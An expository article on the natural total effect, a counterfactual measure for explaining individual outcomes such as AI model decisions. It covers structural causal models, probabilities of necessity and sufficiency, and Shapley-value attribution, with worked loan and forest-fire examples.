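# The natural total effect: explaining a model's outcome by counterfactuals, and what data can say about it

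## Causal models, counterfactuals and the question "why this outcome?"

The natural total effect measures how much chosen inputs contributed to the outcome of a single case. It compares the actual outcome with the outcome expected if those inputs had come out as they ordinarily do. Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, proposed it as a basis for explaining particular events, especially the outputs of AI models, and tested it on image classifiers. The measure belongs to causal inference, a field between statistics and computer science that studies what data can establish about cause and effect. It rests on a view of explanation that the philosopher David Lewis defended in the 1980s.

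### A loan decision as a causal model

Imagine a lender that leaves its decisions to a computer program. An outside analyst can see two things about each application. One is whether it names a guarantor, someone who promises to repay if the borrower does not (X = 1 with a guarantor, X = 0 without). The other is whether the program approved the loan (Y = 1) or refused it (Y = 0). The program also reads the rest of the file, which the analyst never sees. It approves strong files and refuses weak ones, guarantor or no guarantor. For borderline files the guarantor decides. Here are 100 applicants, with invented numbers:

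| Grade of file | Applicants with a guarantor | Applicants without | Decision with a guarantor (Y_1) | Decision without (Y_0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 30 | 10 | approve | approve |
| Borderline | 15 | 15 | approve | refuse |
| Weak | 5 | 25 | refuse | refuse |

This is already a structural causal model: a set of equations that produce each variable from its causes and from unobserved factors. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, build such a model from four ingredients: unobserved background variables, observed variables, one function for each observed variable, and a probability distribution over the background variables. In the loan case the background variables are the grade of the file, K, and whether the applicant knows anyone willing to stand guarantor, G. The observed variables are X and Y, and the functions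 are

X ← G

Y ← 1 if K is strong, or if K is borderline and X = 1; otherwise 0.

The applicant counts in the table give the distribution. The arrow in each equation means that changing X can change Y, but changing Y does not change X.

A unit is one case, which the model represents by one setting of all the unobserved factors. For example, "borderline file, guarantor available" is a unit that makes up 15% of this population. The values of K and G determine X and Y, so the only randomness in the model is in which unit occurs.

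A causal diagram shows which variables depend on which, but not the exact form of the functions. It has a node for each observed variable, an arrow from X to Y if X appears in the equation for Y, and a two-headed arrow between two variables if the unobserved factors behind them are not independent. The loan diagram needs both kinds of arrow, because applicants with strong files usually have a guarantor (30 of 40) and applicants with weak files seldom do (5 of 30). In practice, an analyst can hope for little more than a diagram and some data. Correa, Lee and Bareinboim (2021), in *Nested Counterfactual Identification from Arbitrary Surrogate Experiments*, call access to the full model unfeasible in most real settings and work without it.

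The last two columns of the table hold potential outcomes. The potential outcome Y_x(u) is the value Y would take in unit u with X set to x. To compute it, delete the equation for X, write the constant x in its place, leave the unobserved factors of the unit alone, and solve for Y. The difference between two potential outcomes of one unit is the unit-level total effect of changing X from x' to x:

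TE(u) = Y_x(u) − Y_x'(u).

Adding a guarantor has a total effect of 1 − 0 = 1 for a borderline file and 0 for a strong or weak one. According to Lee and colleagues, the consensus is that X is a cause of the outcome if changing X from some alternative value to its actual value has a non-zero total effect. They give the example of lightning that sets fire to a dry forest, where most units would not have had a fire without the strike.

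The consistency rule links these hypothetical values to observed ones by equating Y_x with the observed Y when X was in fact x. Inside a structural causal model the rule holds automatically, because nothing changes when the equation for X is replaced with the value X already had. For an applicant who had a guarantor and got the loan, the analyst therefore knows that Y_1 = 1 but doesn't know Y_0. The inability to observe both potential outcomes of the same individual is usually called the fundamental problem of causal inference, as Wang, Richardson and Robins (2026) note in *Causal Inference*.

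Wang and colleagues point out that applying the consistency rule to real data requires a well-defined treatment. They give "the effect of obesity on heart disease" as a standard example in which the treatment is not well defined. The same problem arises with a guarantor if the program treats a parent's promise differently from an employer's, because "set X to 1" then describes several different changes. They also list a separate requirement, that one unit's treatment must not affect another's outcome. A lender with a fixed sum to lend would violate it, because giving one applicant a guarantor could cause another to be refused a loan.

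### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels, and the loan table has an answer for each.

Seeing concerns P(y | x), the probability of outcome y among cases where X happens to be x. Of the 50 applicants with a guarantor, 45 got their loan, so P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 0.9. Of the 50 without one, 10 got theirs, so P(Y = 1 | X = 0) = 0.2.

Doing concerns P(y; do(x)), the probability of y if somebody sets X to x for the whole population. If every file had a guarantor, the program would approve the 70 strong and borderline ones. If no file had one, it would approve only the 40 strong ones. So the guarantor raises the approval rate by 0.3, less than half the 0.7 gap the analyst sees in the records.

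The rest of that gap comes from confounding, where unobserved factors influence both an input and the outcome. People with strong files tend to have guarantors and would have got their loans regardless. Wang and colleagues describe the same pattern in job training, where motivated people are more likely to enrol and also more likely to find work whether or not they enrol. Confounding can even reverse the sign of an effect. In a medical model from Bareinboim and colleagues, 74% of patients who took a drug survived, against 32% of those who did not. Yet 25% would survive if everyone took the drug, and 40% if no one did. The drug helps patients with a natural resistance to the disease and harms the others, and doctors prescribe it largely because of a symptom that only resistant patients show. A randomized experiment removes confounding because chance decides who gets the treatment.

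Imagining concerns P(y_x | x', y'), the probability that the outcome would have been y had X been x, among cases where X was x' and the outcome was y'. Of the 40 applicants without a guarantor whom the program refused, 15 had borderline files and 25 had weak ones. With a guarantor, only the 15 would have got loans, so the probability is 15/40, or 0.375. Unlike the other two formulas, this one combines two incompatible situations, what happened and what would have happened had X been different.

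A bet that Wang and colleagues take from the textbook literature illustrates the difference between doing and imagining. Someone offers a player $10,000 for calling a coin toss correctly. The player calls heads and loses. As a policy, calling heads is worth the same as calling tails, so the effect at the level of doing is zero. But given that this player called heads and lost, calling tails would have won $10,000.

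Bareinboim and colleagues proved that for almost every structural causal model, even complete data from lower levels are not enough to answer some questions at higher levels. To answer them, an analyst must add causal assumptions, such as those in a causal diagram.

### Necessity, sufficiency and what data can fix

Two quantities at the level of imagining have names of their own. The probability of necessity is the share, among cases with the input and the outcome both present, in which the outcome would have been absent without the input:

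P(Y_0 = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1).

The probability of sufficiency is the share, among cases with the input and the outcome both absent, in which supplying the input would have produced the outcome:

P(Y_1 = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0).

In the loan example, the probability of sufficiency is the 0.375 computed above. Of the 45 applicants who had a guarantor and got the loan, 30 had strong files and would have got it without one. The other 15 would not, so the probability of necessity is 15/45, or one third.

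Pearl (1999), in *Probabilities of causation*, defined both notions formally using structural models, starting from how courts judge causation. Under a common judicial standard, the plaintiff wins if it is "more probable than not" that the defendant's action caused the damage. By that standard, an approved applicant with a guarantor could not credit the guarantor with the loan, because the probability that the guarantor caused the approval is only one third, even though nine in ten applicants with guarantors are approved.

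The probability of necessity is also an average of unit-level total effects. Among the 45 approved applicants with guarantors, the effect is 1 for the borderline files and 0 for the strong ones, with a mean of one third. Over all 100 applicants, the mean effect is 0.3. The two figures differ because the first averages only over applicants who match the evidence about the case (X = 1 and Y = 1), which is the relevant group when the question is about this applicant. The gap is small only because of the numbers chosen for this example. In the medical model, Bareinboim and colleagues find that of the patients who went without the drug and died, only about 2% would have survived with it.

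All these figures come from the table, which the analyst does not have. What the analyst can learn depends on which quantities the data and assumptions identify, that is, fix to a single value. In *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data*, Raghavan and Bareinboim (2026) give a more exact definition for assumptions in the form of a diagram, requiring that the available distributions determine the quantity uniquely in any model with that diagram. An experiment that assigns guarantors at random identifies the approval rates 0.7 and 0.4, but the lender's records alone do not.

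The records still rule out some values of P(Y = 1; do(X = 1)), even if the analyst has nothing else to go on. By the consistency rule, if everyone had a guarantor, the 45 approved applicants who already have one would still get their loans, and the 5 refused applicants who have one would still be refused. The records don't show how many of the 50 applicants without a guarantor would get the loan if they had one, so the number could be anywhere from 0 to 50. The approval rate therefore lies between 0.45 and 0.95. These are bounds, the lowest and highest values that the stated data and assumptions allow. The true value of 0.7 lies between them, and a million more records of the same kind would not bring them closer together. Tian and Pearl, in *Probabilities of Causation* (2000), derived bounds of this sort for the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency by combining experimental and observational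 data.

### What a why-question asks for

When a refused applicant asks "why?", the question is too vague for anyone to calculate an answer. Lee and colleagues make it precise as a "why-query", written Why(y | e; X), which has three parts in addition to the causal model: the outcome to be explained (y), the observed evidence (e) and a set of explanatory variables (X). For a successful applicant with a guarantor, the outcome is Y = 1, the only explanatory variable is whether the applicant has a guarantor (X), and the evidence is X = 1 and Y = 1.

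Evidence narrows down which unit the case might be, while explanatory variables are those whose values the explainer imagines changing. The same variable can serve as both, but it need not. If the analyst also knew the applicant's home town, that fact could help narrow down the grade of the file without appearing in the explanation.

A more general version of the query also includes what the person asking already knows. Lee and colleagues describe a patient with asthma who is hospitalized after a hard workout. The doctor knows about the asthma, the patient's gym partner knows about the workout, and both ask why the patient was hospitalized. The doctor should hear about the workout and the gym partner about the asthma. For most of their paper, though, they assume that the person asking has no prior knowledge and that the evidence covers every observed variable.

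The answer to a why-question also depends on what the outcome is contrasted with. "Why is the door open?" can mean why it is open rather than closed, or why the door is open rather than the window. In an economic example from Lee and colleagues, the explanation of why American GDP grew by 2% may be quite different when the contrast is an expected 5% than when it is a shrinking economy elsewhere. Lewis (1986), in *Causal Explanation*, shows how a contrast selects among causes. He visited Melbourne in 1979, rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington, because Monash University invited him. His liking for good friends, good philosophy and plenty of trains was also a cause of the trip, but it would equally have been a cause of a trip to any of the other places, so it does not explain why he went to Melbourne rather than to one of them.

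Naming the outcome variable settles what to compare the outcome with when there are only two possible values, but settles much less when there are many. If the program approved a loan, the alternative is that it refused the loan. If an analyst asks why the interest rate was 6%, however, the question does not specify whether to compare it with 4% or 9%. The natural total effect sets the comparison through the inputs, by comparing the actual outcome with the one that ordinary values of those inputs would have produced.

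The idea of explanation used here comes from Lewis, who holds that "to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history". The causes of a car crash might include an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an oncoming car, each of which has its own causes, and so on. Nobody could recount the whole history, so every explanation is partial, and Lewis treats explanation as a matter of degree. An explanation can also deny that something was a cause. If someone asks why a CIA man was present when a head of state dropped dead, "coincidence" is informative because it rules out a plot as part of the causal history.

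Structural causal models fit this picture well, except in how they treat chance. Lewis allows for real chance, and holds that when a chance process yields one result rather than another, no contrastive explanation exists, because the history of the actual result contains nothing that the history of the alternative would have lacked. This cannot happen in a structural causal model. If the lender's program settled close calls with a truly random number, the modeller would include that number as an unobserved factor, and every approval would again have a cause that distinguishes it from a refusal.

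Lee and colleagues take an explanation to be a summary of an event's causes. This requires more than Lewis's account, which offers no way of ranking causes. If one person blames a car crash on the bald tyre, another on the driver's drunkenness and a third on the driver's bad upbringing, Lewis thinks they are interested in different parts of the causal history but don't disagree about it. A method that assigns a number to each input needs a way to weigh the causes. For this, Lee and colleagues draw on psychology, specifically Daniel Kahneman's observation that people asked to explain an event prefer its abnormal causes to its normal ones.

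## How the natural total effect is defined and computed

The total effect in the loan example compares two values of one input in one case. Lee and colleagues find three faults in using it for explanation: it changes only one input at a time, it leaves the comparison value to the analyst, and it ignores how unusual the input's actual value was. The natural total effect is a version that corrects these faults. It is the difference between two outcomes in a single unit, averaged first over possible comparison values and then over the units that fit the evidence.

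### Changing several inputs at once

Suppose it is raining, the sprinkler is on and the grass is wet. Either the rain or the sprinkler alone would have wet the grass, so it would be dry only if both were absent. Removing just one changes nothing, so each has a total effect of zero. Changing one input at a time therefore identifies neither as a cause, although most people would name both.

The remedy is to change a set of inputs together. Call the set Z, and write Z(u) for the values its members have in the actual unit u. Some other unit u', the baseline unit, supplies the comparison values Z(u'). The unit-level natural total effect is

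NTE(Z, Y | u' → u) = Y_{Z(u)}(u) − Y_{Z(u')}(u).

The first term sets the inputs, Z, to the values they already had, so by the consistency rule it equals the actual outcome, Y(u). The second term is the outcome we get by changing Z to the baseline unit's values while keeping all the unobserved factors as they were in the actual case.

In the lawn example, u is this morning and u' is a dry morning with the sprinkler off. The effect is 1 − 0 = 1 if Z contains both rain and sprinkler, and 1 − 1 = 0 if Z contains only the rain.

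When an input in Z changes, any variable outside Z that depends on it changes too, and that change carries through to the outcome Y. The effect is "total" because it includes every route from Z to Y.

### Taking the comparison from ordinary cases

When an input has more than two possible values, the analyst has to choose which alternative to compare with the actual value. For example, a lender might charge 4% on five-year loans, 5% on ten-year loans and 7% on twenty-year loans. For a customer with a ten-year loan, the length of the loan raised the rate by one percentage point compared with a five-year loan, but lowered it by two points compared with a twenty-year loan. Nothing in the definition of the total effect favors either comparison, so even the sign of the effect depends on the analyst's choice.

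Lee and colleagues draw the baseline unit at random from the whole population and average the result:

NTE(Z, Y | u) = E_{u' ~ P(U)} [Y_{Z(u)}(u) − Y_{Z(u')}(u)].

Here E is an average, and its subscript shows where the units come from. This is the natural baseline, with comparison values drawn from the inputs' ordinary distribution instead of chosen by hand. If 50% of the lender's customers borrow for five years, 30% for ten and 20% for twenty, the expected rate after a redraw is 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 7 = 4.9%. The effect of the ten-year term is 5 − 4.9 = 0.1 percentage points.

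Because the effect is an average, increases and decreases can cancel out. If the shares were 60%, 10% and 30% instead, the expected rate would be exactly 5% and the effect would be zero, even though a different term would have raised or lowered the rate.

When Z contains several inputs, all their comparison values come from the same baseline unit, so inputs that usually go together still do after the redraw. For example, if applicants with guarantors usually also offer a house as security, few baseline units will have one without the other.

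The same average also accounts for how unusual a cause is. In another of Lee and colleagues' examples, a fire needs both lightning and oxygen. Lightning has a small probability ε, and oxygen is present with probability 1 − ε. Once a fire is burning, removing either would have prevented it, so both have a total effect of 1. But people explain a fire by the lightning and don't mention the oxygen.

The natural baseline gives the lightning and the oxygen different effects. A random baseline unit lacks lightning with probability 1 − ε, so the effect of the lightning is 1 − ε. It lacks oxygen with probability ε, so the effect of the oxygen is ε. With ε = 0.01, the effects are 0.99 and 0.01. This ranking matches the preference for abnormal causes that Kahneman observed.

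In *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026) trace the idea of weighting alternative values by their probability to 2015 work by Sander Beckers and Joost Vennekens.

"Ordinary" in this definition means frequent, but "normal" can also mean following the rules. Suppose 95% of drivers on a road break the speed limit and one of them crashes because of it. A redraw replaces the speeding with lawful driving only 5% of the time, so the effect of the speeding cannot exceed 0.05. Most people would still blame the speeding, because it is against the rules no matter how many drivers do it.

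An analyst who wants another standard can use another baseline. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) applies the natural total effect to reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards by trial and error, to measure how much the program's actions contributed to its reward. The possible baselines it lists are random actions, the actions of a fixed reference policy, and the actions that the program's own policy would usually take. In one of the paper's test problems, the last of a series of actions can decide whether the reward is 1 or 0. By the definition, a correct last action has an effect of 0.5 when the baseline picks between the two options at random, and 0 when the baseline is a policy that always picks correctly. Both numbers are right, so anyone who reports one should also report the baseline.

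### Averaging over the cases that fit the evidence

Nobody observes the unit itself, since it includes every unobserved factor. The last step therefore averages over all the units that fit the evidence e, weighting each by its probability given that evidence:

NTE(Z, Y | e) = E_{u ~ P(U | e), u' ~ P(U)} [Y_{Z(u)}(u) − Y_{Z(u')}(u)].

The actual unit u comes from the cases that match the evidence, but the baseline unit u' comes from the whole population, because it represents what is ordinary. The two draws are independent, so the formula can be rewritten in a form that is easier to calculate:

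NTE(Z, Y | e) = E[Y | e] − Σ_z P(z) E[Y_z | e].

If the evidence includes the outcome, the first term is the outcome that occurred. The sum runs over all possible values z of the chosen inputs and gives the outcome we would expect if we redrew those inputs for this case.

For the successful loan applicant with a guarantor, the redrawn value is 1 or 0 with equal probability, because half of all applicants have a guarantor. If it is 1, the program approves the loan as before. If it is 0, the program still approves the two thirds of applicants in this position who have strong files. The expected outcome after the redraw is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2/3 = 5/6, so the effect of the guarantor is 1 − 5/6 = 1/6, or about 0.17.

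The formula for this step in the main text of Lee and colleagues' paper draws u from P(U), the whole population, instead of from P(U | e). This must be a slip, because their proofs draw u from the units that fit the observations, and so do Raghavan and Bareinboim when they restate the definition. As printed, the formula would give every applicant the same score whatever the evidence. For the loan data that score would be zero, because the program approves 55% of applicants now and would also approve 55% after a redraw (half of 70% plus half of 40%).

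A smaller discrepancy concerns what the word "natural" refers to. Lee and colleagues apply it to the baseline, while Li and colleagues use the same formula but say it refers to the distribution of u given the evidence.

### A forest fire worked through

Lee and colleagues' main example has two inputs and an unobserved cause. Lightning strikes a tree (X₁ = 1) with probability 0.01. The forest is dry (X₂ = 1) with probability 0.5. Another cause, such as a campfire, is present with probability 0.05 and is enough to start a fire by itself. These three events are independent, and the forest burns (Y = 1) if lightning strikes while it is dry or if the other cause is present. An investigator observes lightning, dryness and fire, but cannot tell whether the other cause was present.

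Lightning in a dry forest guarantees a fire in this model. Seeing the fire therefore adds no information about the other cause, whose probability stays at 0.05. Two kinds of unit fit the evidence:

| | Other cause present | No other cause |
|---|---|---|
| Probability given the evidence | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Fire if there had been no lightning? | yes | no |
| Fire if the forest had been wet? | yes | no |
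| Fire with neither lightning nor dryness? | yes | no |

If another cause was present, no change to the lightning or the dryness would have prevented the fire, and all effects are zero. If there was no other cause, the fire disappears whenever the redraw removes what it needed. That gives three effects:

- Lightning alone: a redraw removes it with probability 0.99, so the effect is 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.9405.
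- Dryness alone: a redraw removes it with probability 0.5, so the effect is 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475.
- Both together: a redraw leaves both in place with probability 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, so the effect is 0.95 × 0.995 = 0.94525.

Lightning and dryness each have a probability of 0.95 of having been a cause of this fire. Lightning's effect is about twice as large only because lightning is rarer. The joint effect is barely larger than the effect of lightning alone, because redrawing the lightning almost always removes the fire. The two single effects add up to 1.4155, well over the joint effect, because a fire that needed both inputs counts in full towards each. The single effects therefore can't be used as shares of the joint effect, and dividing it among the inputs requires another rule.

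The natural total effect depends heavily on which population counts as ordinary. Lee and colleagues remark that dryness would be a good explanation in a tropical rain forest, where it is very uncommon. If the forest were dry only 5% of the time, the effect of dryness would rise to 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, close to that of lightning, even though the fire itself is the same. With the natural baseline, the analyst doesn't have to pick a comparison value but still has to decide whether to compare this forest with rain forests or with forests in general.

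The effect also depends on the evidence. Suppose lightning struck and the forest burned, but nobody recorded whether it was dry. The fire may then have started in a wet forest from some other cause, so the effect of the lightning falls from 0.9405 to about 0.896. Now suppose someone recorded that the forest was wet. Lightning could not have started the fire, so the other cause must have, and the effects of lightning and dryness are both zero.

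A cruder method would subtract the ordinary fire rate from the actual outcome. The ordinary rate is 0.05475, so the difference is 0.94525, which equals the joint effect when the forest was dry. But this method would also give 0.94525 for the fire in the wet forest, where neither lightning nor dryness contributed.

The more general why-query includes what the person asking already knows. This changes only the baseline unit, which now comes from the cases that fit that knowledge. If the person already knows about the lightning, every baseline unit has lightning. The effect of lightning drops to zero and that of dryness remains 0.475, so the explanation is the dryness. If the person knows only that the forest was dry, the explanation is the lightning, with an effect of 0.9405.

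### Inputs and outcomes with two values

With one binary input and a binary outcome, the natural total effect reduces to either the probability of necessity or the probability of sufficiency, multiplied by a measure of how unusual the input was.

Start with a case where X = 1 and Y = 1. With probability P(X = 1), the redraw returns the value that X already had, and the outcome stays at 1. With probability P(X = 0), the outcome becomes Y_0. Among cases that match the evidence, the share in which Y_0 is 0 is the probability of necessity, PN. So the outcome to expect after a redraw is P(X = 1) + P(X = 0) × (1 − PN), and subtracting this from 1 gives

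NTE(X, Y | X = 1, Y = 1) = P(X = 0) × PN.

For the successful applicant with a guarantor, the formula gives 0.5 × 1/3 = 1/6, as before. It also holds with more evidence, provided that PN is calculated for the cases that match all the evidence. For the lightning, PN is 0.95 and the probability of no lightning is 0.99.

When X = 0 and Y = 0, a redraw that returns 0 leaves the outcome at 0. A redraw that returns 1 produces the outcome in a share of cases equal to the probability of sufficiency, PS. Hence

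NTE(X, Y | X = 0, Y = 0) = −P(X = 1) × PS.

If the program refused an applicant who had no guarantor, the effect is −0.5 × 0.375 = −0.1875. The minus sign means that lacking a guarantor lowered this applicant's probability of approval by almost 19 percentage points, compared with an applicant who has the same file and an ordinary chance of having a guarantor.

Because the score is a product, it can be low either because the input probably made no difference or because the input did make a difference but is very common. At a lender where 95% of applicants have a guarantor, the natural total effect of having a guarantor on an approval could never exceed 0.05, even if no loan were ever approved without one. The same happens to a lesser degree in the dry forest, where dryness was a cause of the fire with probability 0.95 but has a natural total effect below one half.

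The natural total effect is therefore the wrong number for a court that applies the "more probable than not" standard. The court needs the probability of necessity without a discount for how common the defendant's conduct is. The discount is what makes the natural total effect suited to choosing which of several causes to mention first.

### Whether the full set of effects captures an event's causes

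Lee and colleagues also prove that their measure's unit-level effects, taken together for every set of inputs against every baseline unit, are both sufficient and necessary to capture the causes of the outcome.

The sufficiency half is a matter of rearranging the definition:

Y_{Z(u')}(u) = Y(u) − NTE(Z, Y | u' → u).

Each potential outcome of the actual unit equals the actual outcome minus the effect for a baseline unit with the required input values. The complete list of effects, together with the actual outcome, therefore contains the same information as the complete list of potential outcomes. In the forest fire example, the list of potential outcomes has nine entries, because each of the two inputs can be left alone, set to 1 or set to 0. Ten such inputs would give 3^10 = 59,049 entries.

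The argument needs every combination of input values to occur in some unit. If two inputs always take the same value, no baseline unit has one without the other, so their separate effects cannot be determined. The theorem is also about unit-level effects, and averaging them can lose information, as the zero effect of the ten-year loan showed.

Lee and colleagues illustrate the necessity half with a story about job interviews. A candidate applies to two companies, A and B. Each makes an offer if at least one senior manager refers the candidate or if the candidate passes the final interview. All the managers refer her, she passes every interview and both companies make an offer. The only difference is that nobody can pass the first interview at company A without a referral, while at company B she got her interviews independently of the referrals. Lee and colleagues conclude that only the referrals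 caused the offer at A, whereas at B the interviews were causes too.

With two managers and one interview, the companies compare as follows:

| Change | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| One manager withdraws the referral | offer | offer |
| The candidate fails the interview | offer | offer |
| Both managers withdraw | no offer | offer |
| Both withdraw and she fails the interview | no offer | no offer |
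| Both withdraw but somebody passes her anyway | offer | offer |

The companies differ only when both managers withdraw and the interview is not held fixed. The joint effect of the two referrals, relative to a baseline with no referrals, is 1 at company A and 0 at company B. Every other effect is the same at both. Without this effect, the collection would not distinguish the companies, even though the causes of the offer differ. Lee and colleagues build similar pairs of companies for larger and smaller sets of inputs by varying the number of managers and interviews.

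Each effect is "necessary" only in the sense that it alone can distinguish some pair of models with different causes. This doesn't imply that explaining a particular event requires all of the effects, and Lee and colleagues say explicitly that they don't claim every effect matters in every model. This sense of "necessary" is also unrelated to the probability of necessity.

The construction also has a gap. If there are no interviews, companies A and B are identical, so we cannot use the story to show that the joint effect of all the inputs is ever needed. We can fill this gap by comparing the wet lawn with a second lawn, where it is also raining with the sprinkler on, but a leaking pipe would keep the grass wet regardless. On both lawns, removing only the rain or only the sprinkler changes nothing. Removing both dries only the first lawn.

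A complete list of potential outcomes may not capture an event's causes. Halpern and Pearl (2001) distinguished the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without an input from whether the input actually caused it. Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Productive Actual Causation*, describe the difference as one between dependence and production. An outcome depends on a cause if the outcome would have been different without the cause, while a cause produces an outcome if its influence reaches the outcome through a chain of intermediate events.

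In the standard example, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it. Almost everyone says that Suzy caused the shattering and Billy did not. Yet the bottle survives only if neither of them throws, just as the grass stays dry only if there is neither rain nor sprinkler. If the two throws are the only inputs, the potential outcomes match those of the lawn, so all the natural total effects are the same too, even though rain and sprinkler are both causes and only Suzy's throw is.

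The collection can distinguish the stories if the model also records whose rock hit the bottle. Billy's rock did not hit it, and if we hold that fixed, the bottle survives when Suzy doesn't throw. If we hold fixed that Suzy's rock hit, Billy's throw makes no difference. Lee and Bareinboim conclude that some disputes about what caused an event are about which intermediate variables belong in the model. Their own definition of a cause, which requires both dependence and production, supports the verdicts on the two companies, at least in the simplest version with one manager and one interview.

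The same problem arises in decisions that people are likely to contest. Urbaniak and colleagues imagine a bank that rejects all women and checks the credit only of men. It turns down a woman with bad credit. If she had been a man, the bank would still have rejected her for her credit. If her credit had been good, the bank would still have rejected her without checking it. So her gender and her credit each have a natural total effect of zero. Their joint effect is negative, and its size equals the proportion of applicants who are men with good credit. We can't tell from any of these effects that the bank rejected her for her gender.

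An intermediate variable helps here too, namely whether the applicant failed a credit check. She did not fail one, because she never had one. Redrawing her gender together with this variable would sometimes get her the loan, so their joint effect is not zero. Redrawing her credit together with this variable would never get her the loan, because she would still be a woman.

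## Dividing the effect among several inputs

An analyst could redraw any of the 2^k subsets of k inputs, and each subset has its own natural total effect. Excluding the empty subset, there are three effects for two inputs, 1,023 for ten and more than a million for twenty. A list that long is little help to someone who asks why a forest burned. Lee and colleagues call an explanation parsimonious if it reports a fixed number of figures per input, however many inputs there are, which the full list of effects does not do.

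Reporting only the effects of single inputs would shorten the list, but those effects don't add up to the joint effect. In the forest fire example, lightning has an effect of 0.9405 and dryness 0.475, which sum to more than their joint effect of 0.94525. In the wet lawn example, rain and sprinkler each have an effect of zero, so the sum is less than their joint effect. We want one number per input, with the numbers adding up to the joint effect.

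### What one input adds to the others

The building block is the generalized direct effect, which measures how much an input X adds to the effect of a set Z that does not contain it:

GDE_Z(X, Y | e) = NTE(Z ∪ {X}, Y | e) − NTE(Z, Y | e).

For a single unit u and baseline unit u', the actual outcome appears in both natural total effects and cancels, leaving

GDE_Z(X, Y | u' → u) = Y_{Z(u')}(u) − Y_{Z(u'), X(u')}(u).

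We first change the inputs in Z to their baseline values and note the outcome. Then we change X as well and measure how much further the outcome moves.

In the forest fire, the generalized direct effect of dryness given lightning is 0.94525 − 0.9405 = 0.00475. It is tiny because dryness can matter only in the 1% of redraws where lightning strikes again. The effect of lightning given dryness is much larger, 0.94525 − 0.475 = 0.47025, because the forest is dry in half of the redraws.

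"Direct" refers to variables that lie between X and the outcome. If Z contains such a variable, that variable stays at its baseline value when X changes, so X cannot influence the outcome through it. If Z is empty, nothing is held at baseline, so the generalized direct effect of X is its natural total effect. Other choices of Z block some routes from X to the outcome and leave others open.

These effects add up to the whole in any order. Arrange the inputs in some order X₁, X₂, …, X_k, and let S_j be the set of the first j inputs, so that S₀ is empty. The generalized direct effect of X_j given the inputs before it is NTE(S_j) − NTE(S_{j−1}). For three inputs the sum is

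[NTE(S₁) − NTE(S₀)] + [NTE(S₂) − NTE(S₁)] + [NTE(S₃) − NTE(S₂)].

NTE(S₁) and NTE(S₂) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. NTE(S₀) is zero because S₀ contains no inputs to redraw. This leaves NTE(S₃), the effect of all three inputs. The sum is called telescoping, and its terms cancel in the same way for any number of inputs.

Lee and colleagues call this result the decomposition theorem and prove it by induction, adding one input at a time. The theorem makes no assumptions about the form of the equations. It holds even when the inputs interact, cause one another or are confounded by unobserved factors, because it only regroups differences that the analyst has already defined. For the same reason, the full set of generalized direct effects contains the same information as the full set of natural total effects. It is no smaller, however, since three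 inputs have twelve generalized direct effects and seven natural total effects.

### Averaging over the orders

The total is the same in every order, but an input's part of it is not:

| Order of redrawing | Lightning | Dryness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightning, then dryness | 0.9405 | 0.00475 | 0.94525 |
| Dryness, then lightning | 0.47025 | 0.475 | 0.94525 |
| Average | 0.705 | 0.240 | 0.94525 |

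Whichever input goes first gets the credit for all the fires that either redraw would have removed. Nothing in the forest settles which should go first, so Lee and colleagues average over all the orders, giving each the same weight. The result is the counterfactual Shapley value of X:

φ_X = E_π [GDE_{π<X}(X, Y | e)],

where π is an order drawn at random and π<X is the set of inputs that come before X in it. The name comes from the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, who proposed this kind of average in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of cooperation among the players of a game. Since the generalized direct effects sum to the natural total effect of all the inputs in every single order, their averages sum to it too.

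For the forest fire, the shares are 0.705375 for lightning and 0.239875 for dryness. If the investigator redraws the two inputs one after the other, in random order, these are the probabilities that the fire goes out when the lightning is redrawn and when the dryness is redrawn. They add up to 0.94525, the probability that the fire goes out at some point. In a rain forest that is dry only 5% of the time, the shares would be 0.494 and 0.456, close to an even split.

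An input's part depends only on which inputs come before it, not on their order, so the average over orders is also a weighted average over subsets. *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions* (Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2022) gives the weight of a subset with s members as 1/k divided by the number of ways to choose s inputs from the other k − 1. The input is equally likely to come at any of the k positions, and all subsets of the right size are equally likely to precede it. With three inputs, the weights are 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each of the other inputs alone and 1/3 for both.

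There is also an argument for this average from first principles. Jung and colleagues list four requirements for measuring contributions:

- The shares add up to the whole.
- An input that never makes a difference gets nothing.
- Two inputs that always make the same difference get the same share.
- The shares of any group of inputs add up to roughly that group's effect, with the errors as small as possible in a weighted least-squares sense.

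They prove that only the Shapley average meets all four requirements. Their theorem is about a version that uses interventions instead of counterfactuals, but the requirements are just as reasonable for counterfactuals.

The third requirement is the most open to dispute, because it compares two inputs only by the difference they make. If one of them causes the other, an analyst might want to count only the orders in which causes come before their effects. By the decomposition theorem, the shares computed from those orders would also sum to the joint effect, so the sum can't be used to show that one set of orders is better than another.

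### How the shares treat interactions

An interaction is the part of a joint effect that the separate effects leave out. In an example from Lee and colleagues, three inputs determine the outcome by the equation

Y = αZ + βX + γW − δXW.

All three inputs are 0 in the actual case and −1 in the baseline unit. Changing X alone lowers the outcome by β, and changing W alone lowers it by γ, because the product XW stays at 0 in both cases. Changing both makes the product 1, which lowers the outcome by a further δ. The generalized direct effect of X is therefore β if W has not yet changed, and β + δ if it has.

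W comes before X in half of the orders, so the share of X is β + δ/2. By the same reasoning, the share of W is γ + δ/2. Z is not part of the interaction, so its share is α. The three shares sum to α + β + γ + δ, the effect of changing everything.

The even split is a general property of Shapley values. As *InstaSHAP* (2025) explains, they divide the value of each interaction equally among the inputs involved, so three inputs that matter only in combination would each get a third.

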